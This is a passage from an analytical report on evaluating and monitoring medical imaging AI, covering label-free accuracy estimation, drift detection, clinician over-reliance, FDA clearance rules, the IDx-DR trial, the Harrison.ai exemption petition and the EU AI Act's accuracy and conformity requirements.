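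Regular labelling is feasible for some services. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three products that detect brain haemorrhages, using 1,071 to 1,200 labelled scans per product from more than 15 months of routine use. That is at most about 80 scans a month per product. Calculated from the published counts, sensitivity was 97%, 95% and 93%, and specificity was 75%, 91% and 92%. Estimates from a single month would be much less precise. The third product's sample contained at most about 19 haemorrhages a month, so one extra miss would lower that month's sensitivity by five percentage points.

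### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a classifier is calibrated on a hospital's patients, its average confidence equals its accuracy there, so the hospital can estimate accuracy without labels. Calibration often fails when the data shift, so *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence threshold instead. The threshold is set on labelled data from the original source so that the share of answers above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is 93.5% accurate on that data, 93.5% of its answers lie above the threshold. If only 85% of its answers at a new hospital do, its estimated accuracy there is 85%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

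The accuracy estimate still assumes that accuracy rises with the share of answers above the threshold. A higher-contrast scanner could increase that share while causing more errors, so the estimate would rise as accuracy fell.

Garg and colleagues prove that every such method has this weakness. In a simplified version of their example, X-rays are either cloudy or clear, and a classifier answers "pneumonia" for every cloudy one. Half the patients in the test set are ill. X-rays are cloudy for 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, so 60% of all X-rays are cloudy. The classifier is right on 75% of the cloudy X-rays, 87.5% of the clear ones and 80% overall. At a new hospital, only 36% of the X-rays are cloudy.

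Perhaps only the prevalence has changed, and ill and healthy patients produce cloudy images as often as before. The prevalence must then be 10%, and the accuracy is

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.7=72\%.$$

Or perhaps a cloudy image still means a 75% chance of pneumonia, as in the test set, and a clear one still means 12.5%. The accuracy is then

$$0.36\times0.75+0.64\times0.875=83\%.$$

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether accuracy has fallen or risen. The classifier's originally calibrated confidences would average 83%, which matches its accuracy in the second case but is 11 points too high in the first.

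More generally, Garg and colleagues show that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can't be identified unless assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each image. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that many estimators assume this relationship hasn't changed, as in the second case above. That would be a poor assumption for a hospital where pneumonia had simply become rarer.

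Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, try to estimate measures besides accuracy. They adjust confidence separately for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They then combine three estimates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

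| Estimated measure | Best earlier method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| AUC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| Sensitivity | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Share of positive answers that are right | 27.32 | 24.10 |

These figures average three tasks, two of which use small photographs of everyday objects, mostly with artificial distortions. The third uses skin lesion images from seven outside collections. An average error of three points may be small enough to notice a large drop in accuracy, but 16 points is far too large for sensitivity, because a classifier estimated to find 90% of cases could easily find only 74%. Li and colleagues recommend a small labelled sample when the shift is severe, and they describe their tool as an aid that can't guarantee safe deployment. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), which ranks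 chest X-ray models without labels, calls performance estimation from unlabelled data an open problem.

### Drift alarms and real drops in performance

A drift detector compares new images with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026), such alarms correctly detected changes in the images but were a poor guide to performance. Guan and Zhou tested a model that labels tissue images as tumour or normal on images from two new sites with different scanners. All four drift measures showed a large shift at both sites. One measure rose to about 130 times its normal level at the first site and 270 times at the second.

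The model's AUC fell by 0.23 to 0.25 at the first site but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second, even though the shift measure was higher there. If a hospital had stopped using the model after either alarm, that decision would have been right only at the first site.

Average confidence did distinguish the two sites. Guan and Zhou measured how far the tumour probabilities lay from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first site and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the second. The evidence is weak because each site's 20 batches came from a single scanner, so they amount to two cases rather than 40. Every batch was also half tumour and half normal, so the experiment didn't test a change in prevalence. A model that became confidently wrong would also pass this check.

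A harmless alarm has also occurred in routine use, although not in imaging. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a change in the recorded values of one blood test, and that the change could have affected predictions if the test had mattered more to the model.

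Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried several checks together on two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. At one trust, the monitoring system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of those had real quality issues, mostly poor positioning. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, the researchers also ran a chart that accumulated evidence that the odds of a positive answer had doubled or halved. Most findings were stable, but the charts signalled a change in four.

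The researchers didn't compare these four signals with correct diagnoses, so the signals may not reflect any loss of accuracy. Some may also be due to chance. The researchers set each chart to have about a 5% probability of a false alarm, so a hospital that ran 40 such charts would expect about two false alarms.

### Comparing an AI product with other networks

Most of these checks look for changes across many patients, but disagreement between networks can warn a radiologist about a single patient. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to detect brain haemorrhages and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 head CT scans. The method needs labels to train the five networks, but it doesn't need labels for new patients or access to the product's internals.

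| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong in 35% of the cases where at least one of the five networks disagreed and in 8.5% of the cases where all five agreed. At least one network disagreed in 77% of the product's errors. In the other 138 errors, all five gave the same wrong answer, mostly on very subtle haemorrhages or on features that look like haemorrhages. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss these errors.

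The usefulness of the warnings depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, Fang and colleagues calculate that warnings about positive answers would give a relative accuracy gain of 38%, with false warnings in 0.14% of cases. Warnings about negative answers would give a gain of only 0.41%, with false warnings in 1.4% of cases. The calculation assumes that a radiologist who receives a correct warning will correct the product's error. The study did not test this assumption with readers.

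### Logs and registries

All of this requires records. At the second British trust, the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before Luis and colleagues had extracted them, so they could analyse images and AI outputs at only one trust. *A global log for medical AI* proposes a shared format called MedLog. Each entry would record one use of a model, including the model's version, input, output and, where known, the patient's outcome. Evaluators could then use labels that arrive late to update the scores for the period in which the model gave the answers.

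The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the outputs of deployed imaging AI with radiologists' reports. Pooling results from many hospitals can reveal problems too rare to notice at a single hospital. But agreement with a report doesn't prove that the AI is right, especially if the radiologist saw its output before writing the report.

A hospital also has to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends fixed warning and stop thresholds that lead to an investigation, a suspension or a supervised update. It describes deterioration over time as a risk that departments should watch for, not something that happens to every product.

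### When readers agree with the AI

Luis and colleagues also studied four readers at each trust, who accepted or rejected AI results for 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. The readers' agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 71% to 83%, based on the researchers' statistical model, although neither AI product had been updated. If that trust had used the readers' decisions as correct answers, the AI's accuracy would have appeared to improve by 12 points.

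The rise could mean that readers had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Luis and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no independent diagnoses. One of the four readers agreed with the AI more over time and another agreed less, but none crossed the limits the researchers had set for a confirmed change.

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice give clearer evidence of over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

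Good advice doesn't always help either. In the study of 9,954 head CT scans, the AI did not significantly improve radiologists' diagnostic performance or reporting time. Their accuracy was above 99% with and without it, which left little to improve. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* found more benefit among junior radiologists. In 682 trauma patients, the juniors and the AI did better together than either alone.

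### Does showing the confidence help?

A number beside a classifier's answer might tell readers when to be sceptical, but this seems to depend on what the number represents and what the reader can add. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested several forms of AI support with doctors and other raters who were diagnosing images of skin lesions. When the raters saw a probability for each possible diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve their accuracy. The raters had to name the diagnosis, so the full list gave them more usable information. When the researchers made the AI's probabilities wrong, the same display misled raters at every level of experience.

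That experiment compares AI support with no support, so it doesn't isolate the effect of showing people the model's confidence. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) does, although its participants were online workers predicting people's incomes, not clinicians. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on its advice more when confidence was high, but their joint accuracy with the model did not improve. The researchers suggest that people need knowledge the model lacks in order to correct its errors, and these participants may have had little of it.

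Radiologists do have such knowledge, but they don't necessarily combine it well with a probability. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gave professional radiologists AI probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions tended to make diagnoses better, and uncertain ones tended to make them worse. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their diagnoses.

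### When handing cases to people helps

These results suggest that a hospital might do better to hide uncertain answers and let a person decide alone. If a classifier hands over a share $r$ of its cases, the joint accuracy changes by

$$r\,(h-k),$$

where $h$ is the person's accuracy on those cases and $k$ is the classifier's. Suppose the classifier hands over the 10% of images on which it is least confident and is right on 60% of those. A physician who is right on 80% of them raises overall accuracy by two points, and one who is right on 55% lowers it by half a point. Both physicians could be right on 95% of ordinary images, so a hospital needs to measure their accuracy on the difficult ones.

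Breast screening is a favourable example. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used past mammograms to simulate a system in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and a radiologist decides the rest. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but the combined system exceeded the radiologists' sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and their specificity by 1.0, while deciding 63% of the mammograms automatically. The AI and the radiologists evidently tended to make errors on different cases.

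The simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made when they were reading every mammogram. It therefore assumes that they would judge a referred image the same way if they knew the AI had declined to answer. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed hospital patients and chose treatments. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told them so, their accuracy recovered to 64%.

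So withholding bad advice removed most of the harm, although each of these figures has a margin of error of about ten points. But the kind of error changed, and clinicians who learned that the system had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital could test for this by occasionally withholding the AI's answer at random and comparing the diagnoses that clinicians miss.

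## What US regulators ask of medical imaging software

The FDA's rules for software that detects disease in medical images don't mention trust scores. The rules for two important types of this software require sensitivity, specificity and related measures. They don't mention calibration or set minimum values for those measures. The FDA judges the results against the product's intended use, which states its purpose, patients, setting and users.

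### Two routes to the US market

US law divides medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need (Federal Register, 2025). The products in this section are in class II, which means the general rules for all devices aren't enough for them, but the FDA knows enough to write extra requirements, called special controls, for each type. Class III devices need full premarket approval.

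Most class II imaging software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The company files a notification and can't sell the device until the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first device of a new type has no equivalent, so its maker can request a De Novo decision, in which the FDA creates the type and writes its special controls. Later devices of that type can use the 510(k) route but must meet the same controls.

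Two De Novo decisions in 2018 created the device types discussed here. One was for OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on X-rays, and the other was for IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025) dates the OsteoDetect classification to May 24, 2018, but the agency did not publish the rule until June 2025.

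### Software that assists a reader

21 CFR 892.2090 (reproduced on CustomsMobile) covers software that helps a clinician find, locate and characterise fractures, lesions and other signs of disease. The software's maker must specify its test protocol in advance, so it can't wait for the results and then choose the threshold or measure that makes the software look best.

A standalone test compares the software's answers with the reference standard, without a human reader. The rule suggests sensitivity, specificity, a plot of the two across thresholds, and the shares of positive and negative answers that are right. It also suggests the likelihood ratio, which for a positive answer is

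$$\text{LR}^{+}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} .$$

The hypothetical pneumonia classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has a positive likelihood ratio of 16. At a prevalence of 10%, a flag therefore raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 16:9, or a probability of 64%. If the software also marks where the disease is, the company has to test whether the marks are in the right place. Otherwise, a classifier could be counted as correct for flagging a patient with pneumonia because of a harmless shadow in the other lung.

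The test images have to represent typical patients. A company may add cases only to get enough from important groups, such as patients with a second disease or images from a particular scanner, so that it can calculate a confidence interval for each group. An accuracy or NetTrustScore averaged over all patients can't satisfy this requirement.

The company also has to show that the intended users detect or diagnose disease better with the software than without it. The usual design is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which a group of clinicians reads the same images with and without the software. The analysis accounts for differences between readers and between patients. The FDA commonly recommends this design, although the American College of Radiology points out that the rules don't explicitly require it. Testing the software alone isn't enough because readers may follow its mistakes,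 as they did in the mammography experiment.

The rule lists its accuracy measures as examples, so a company could presumably also submit a Brier score or a NetTrustScore, but neither would show that readers perform better with the software.

The label must describe the patients, the intended reader, the compatible equipment and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also break down the test results by factors such as anatomy, demographics and imaging equipment. A hospital can use this breakdown to check whether the test covered its own patients and scanners.

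### Software that screens the retina

The rule for retinal software, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires the company to report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values (the shares of positive and negative answers that are right), each with a confidence interval, for every disease or condition the software reports. It does not require a reader study. The full text is in *Diagnostic Devices* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

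The rule also forbids treating several samples from one patient as independent without adequate justification. The airway study would have trouble meeting either requirement.

Since the result depends heavily on the photograph, the company has to measure how much performance varies with the camera and the person operating it. It also has to provide a training programme and test whether it works. The label must warn that the software gives only a screening diagnosis and doesn't screen for other diseases, and that patients need follow-up care.

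### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the FDA's first authorisation of an AI system that makes a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx, which makes the system, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints and statistics.

Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The software had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, which in this trial included diabetic swelling of the central retina. Patients at that stage should see a specialist.

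Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. They took two per eye, and the software showed whether the quality was sufficient. After three failed attempts, they dilated the patient's pupils and could try three more times.

The reference standard was based on better images than the software received. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's output. An outside company locked the software before the trial and withheld the results and images from IDx until the end.

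The researchers had decided in advance that success meant rejecting, for both measures, the hypothesis that the true value was below a fixed minimum. Abràmoff and colleagues also list higher "superiority" endpoints, which they had discussed with the FDA.

| | Minimum to rule out | Superiority endpoint | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
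| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded their higher targets, and specificity did so convincingly. The interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial established that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but a value slightly below 85% remains plausible.

These percentages come from 819 patients with usable results. The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who didn't, a raw specificity of 89.5%. The published figure corrects for a change partway through the trial, when the researchers began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

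The main analysis excluded another 73 patients who had completed the procedures. For 33 of them, the software never accepted the photographs. Ten of these 33 had the disease, and counting all ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%. That assumption is harsh if a clinic refers everyone whose photographs fail. The other 40 had no complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, with the software wrong about all 40, sensitivity would be 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, still above the minimum.

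An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points partly to the stricter reference standard, since the laboratory graders had seen only the same flat images as the software. Using novice photographers and recruiting patients from ordinary practices probably contributed too. If a company had submitted only the laboratory result, it would have led the FDA to expect much higher sensitivity than the software achieved in primary care.

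In the trial, age, sex, race and ethnicity had no significant effect on sensitivity. But the software missed only 25 patients, so a moderate difference between groups could easily have gone undetected.

In the trial, 73% of alarms were right, but the extra recruitment had raised the share of patients with the disease. Among the 500 patients recruited the ordinary way, 19% had the disease, and at that rate about 69% of alarms would be right. At a practice where 10% of patients have it, about 51% would be right.

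For each patient, IDx-DR outputs one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or images inadequate. It doesn't output a confidence value that could be used to compute a trust score. Treating every answer as fully confident would make its NetTrustScore equal to its accuracy, 0.89. A system with the reverse of IDx-DR's errors, missing 65 patients with the disease and raising 25 false alarms, would also score 0.89, but it would fail the trial because its sensitivity would be only 67%.

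### New cameras and competing systems

An authorisation covers a particular product, so later versions need their own review. The FDA cleared IDx-DR again in June 2021 through a 510(k) (FDA, 2021). *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which the maker, by then called Digital Diagnostics, ran at eight practices in 2023. The study tested an improved version with a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two and captures less of the retina.

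A competitor, AEYE-DS, also has prospective evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

### What companies submit for assisted reading

Prospective trials are less common elsewhere. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) describes them as "relatively lacking" for AI devices and says developers train most medical imaging models on retrospective data alone. It also reports that many radiology practices find products perform worse than expected on their own patients.

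The amount of evidence varies a lot between products. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide for regulatory professionals, describes a lung product tested on 200 CT scans, with a reported sensitivity of 94.3%. Innolitics' *FractureDetect (FX)*, a consultancy's summary of an FDA filing, describes a standalone test on 11,970 X-rays, with 95.1% sensitivity and 89.3% specificity.

FractureDetect's reader study was much smaller, at 175 cases, according to Innolitics. A panel of three orthopaedic surgeons or radiologists decided which images showed a fracture. The product covers 12 parts of the body, so an even split would give about 1,000 images per part in the standalone test but only about 15 cases per part in the reader study. The reader study could show that clinicians improve on average with the software, but not that they improve for hips or elbows.

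Some authorised products show clinicians a confidence score. One product for three-dimensional mammography rates each finding and each case from 0% to 100%, which Innolitics describes as the algorithm's confidence that the finding or case is malignant. Innolitics states that higher ratings mean higher confidence but does not claim that the ratings are calibrated. The evidence for the product came mainly from a reader study and standalone tests.

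The description of QuantX, another breast imaging product, avoids the misunderstanding more directly by stating that the QI Score is not a "probability of malignancy" (quoted by Innolitics). The score organises a reference collection of similar cases for the radiologist to consult. The main test of QuantX was again whether readers diagnosed cancer better with it.

The label can also limit how much clinicians should rely on the software's output. According to Innolitics' summary, OsteoDetect's warnings tell clinicians not to use its output as the primary interpretation and to check the original images for everything else. A test-set score could not replace these conditions on use.

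### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let experienced manufacturers skip 510(k) review for some new radiology products. The petition covered software that detects disease, helps diagnose it, or does both, as well as triage software that moves urgent scans up the reading list.

A company would qualify for the triage exemption if it already had a clearance for triage software. For the other three types, one clearance under any of the three rules would be enough. The existing special controls, including the testing requirements, would stay in force, but the FDA would no longer check the test results before the product went on sale. The company would also have to monitor its products in use, make instructions available on screen, and sell only to sites that trained qualified users.

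In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration had made a broader proposal to end the FDA's 510(k) review for whole categories of devices, including AI for reading scans. The Biden administration dropped the plan, as AuntMinnie reports in *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

This time the law gave the FDA 180 days from receiving the petition to answer it, after which the petition would count as granted. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the submission date as October 22, 2025, which puts the deadline at about April 20, 2026.

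Harrison.ai makes its case in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on its website that cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Its most concrete complaint is about software that looks for more than 100 findings in one image, as a radiologist does. The company's nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans.

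A reader study with 50 positive cases for each of 100 findings would need 5,000 positive findings, and those for rare diseases would be difficult to collect. That difficulty does not justify assuming that the software detects rare findings.

While the petition was pending, the FDA cleared one of Harrison.ai's own products, the triage software Annalise Enterprise. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the application as received on November 28, 2025, and cleared on March 3, 2026. The evidence included a standalone test on past CT scans from five US hospital network sites, according to Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise*. The 95-day review period doesn't include the time needed to collect the data.

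### What the radiologists wanted

RSNA opposed the exemption. It argued that success with one product doesn't guarantee success with another, because a network for mammograms and one for lung nodules work with different images, patients and diseases. It also warned that failures can go unnoticed, since a missed tumour may not attract attention the way a broken scanner usually does. With monitoring after sale still underdeveloped, RSNA feared that ending premarket review would leave almost no independent check.

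The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) focuses on what the FDA should require if it granted a modified exemption. Products would have to work with an independent national registry, and only hospitals that took part in the registry could buy them. Companies would also have to publish a summary of each product's performance. The public now learns about a product mainly from its 510(k) summary, which exempt products would no longer have.

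The College's members worried that without FDA review, more of the work of checking the software would fall to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. A large teaching hospital might be able to do this, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

The College was closer to Harrison.ai on reader studies. It suggested that the FDA could rely on standalone accuracy, instead of proof that readers improve, if use of the software were limited to people qualified to interpret the images themselves. Harrison.ai also favours this because it says clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations. The experiments on over-reliance weaken that argument, because wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists who were fully qualified to read the mammograms alone.

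### The FDA's refusal

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, in a 16-page letter. Carey quotes the letter at length in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* and reports that most comments on the petition opposed it.

The letter's central argument is that an earlier clearance is weak evidence about a company's next device. Clearance means the FDA found one product substantially equivalent to another. It doesn't show that the company is good at developing such software, or that it will follow the same process next time. According to the FDA, a new use can require different expertise, data and reference standards.

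The agency supported this with its own records. It had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. According to Carey's account of the letter, every hold involved problems with the test methods or results, and many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai's post describes the same statistic but reports testing problems in "most cases" rather than all.

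Harrison.ai sees the holds as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations, while the FDA sees them as a sign that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence. The figure is consistent with both interpretations because it doesn't distinguish dangerous products from badly documented ones. It does weaken the petition's premise, because these companies evidently hadn't learned from a previous clearance what the FDA would accept. Knowing what changed between each hold and the clearance, such as a lower performance claim or a narrower use, would help show which interpretation is right.

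The FDA also rejected the idea that one kind of clearance could substitute for another. Tests of detection software check whether it finds suspicious areas, while diagnostic software may only score an area that the radiologist has already marked. A company's software could therefore do well at diagnosis without the company ever having tested its detection.

When the FDA considers an exemption, it also asks whether users would readily notice a change in the device after sale, before it caused harm. The petitioner argued that radiologists would notice by looking at the images. The FDA answered that the true diagnosis often isn't available in time. For example, a radiologist who sees a suspicious area on a screening mammogram may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right.

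Finally, each company would have judged the risks of its own product and decided what monitoring was proportionate. Under the petition, the FDA would have had no way to evaluate these monitoring plans individually. The agency suggested that companies discuss their ideas with it before submitting and use predetermined change control plans for some of what the petition sought.

Since the denial, Harrison.ai has called for changes within the existing system. It wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries, count faster reading as a clinical benefit, and record how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's objections. Those records would be useful evidence for either side, since nobody knows how many findings companies remove this way or how well the software detected them.

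### Planning changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company update its software without a new submission for each update. The company describes the planned changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. For example, the maker of a pneumonia classifier might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Under the plan, the company could release the new version only if the confidence interval for its sensitivity, measured on 400 new pneumonia cases, was entirely above 85%.

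Because a retrained network can behave differently from the old one, each update needs its own test, with fresh cases from the new scanner.

Parts of this approach are already in the regulations. eCFR's *Radiology Devices* lists a type of measurement software whose official name includes "with predetermined change control plan". Software that guides an operator towards better images needs a protocol for future changes, with measures, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis. The less detailed rule for retinal software requires a protocol describing what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

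RSNA calls the plans voluntary and "inconsistently implemented", and wants the FDA to make them mandatory. It also wants hospitals as well as vendors to report problems directly to the FDA, because a vendor can't see how its product interacts with others in the same department. It asks for detailed version histories, so that a practice can tell whether an update caused a change in results.

Harrison.ai objects that the plans, as the FDA now runs them, don't solve its main problem. Updating a pneumonia classifier for a new scanner differs from adding dozens of diseases, each of which needs its own evidence.

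### Guidance still in draft

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices and how they should manage them over their lifetime. The agency has not yet finalised it. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on the B-list, for work to be done if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, the FDA moved the guidance to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI. Even when final, the guidance would contain only recommendations, unlike the special controls, which are binding.

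## Evidence rules for finance and security, and the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its strictest product rules to systems it classes as high-risk, including most diagnostic imaging software, credit scoring and some face recognition. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, but it doesn't mention trust scores or set a minimum accuracy. In finance, US bank supervisors also publish guidance on testing models, and in security, face recognition has its own error rates and standards.

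### What Article 15 requires

The central provision, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An accuracy that was acceptable in 2024 might therefore be too low a few years later.

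The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't specify which metrics to use, so the maker of the hypothetical pneumonia classifier could declare an accuracy of 93.5%, a sensitivity of 80%, or both. It could presumably add a NetTrustScore, but a hospital couldn't interpret that number without knowing how many of the test patients were ill.

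In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a provider may achieve it with backup systems. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, feedback loops in which the system's mistakes affect its later training. For example, a classifier's mistakes can return as training labels if it retrains on reports by radiologists who saw its answers before writing them.

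The cybersecurity requirement covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network err, and attacks on training data. A randomized smoothing certificate would be relevant evidence, but Article 15 doesn't specify how large an input change a network must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 analysis of these provisions, tries to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research so that standards bodies can turn those terms into tests. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

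### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The classifier's purpose mainly determines whether the provider does this itself or involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| Classifier | Place in the Act | Who assesses it | Obligations start |
|---|---|---|---|
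| Credit scoring of individuals | Stand-alone high-risk system | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Face recognition that searches for people in a crowd | Stand-alone high-risk system, where the Act permits its use | The provider or an outside body, depending on the standards used | December 2, 2027 |
| Software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays | High-risk medical device | A notified body, under medical device law | August 2, 2028 |
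| One-to-one face check for a new bank account | Normally not high-risk | Nobody, under these rules | None |

Annex III lists credit scoring as a stand-alone high-risk use. This would cover the network that predicted credit card default in the trust-score study if a lender used it to assess people in the EU. Annex III exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a classifier that looks for forged documents would not normally fall under the high-risk rules.

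For credit scoring, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control with no notified body. The procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. This isn't certification by ISO's definition, which requires assurance from an independent body. The Commission can move these systems to outside assessment if internal control fails to prevent harm.

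Providers of high-risk biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, a market surveillance authority does this assessment instead.

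A medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an outside assessment and the device either is an AI system or contains one as a safety component. This covers nearly all diagnostic software. The outside assessor, called a notified body, checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies that the provider follows the device procedure even if the device also matches one of the uses in Annex III.

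A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, days before most high-risk obligations were due to start. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

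The Commission proposed tying the start of the obligations to its confirmation that standards and other tools were available. The Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The obligations will start on those dates even if no accuracy standard is ready.

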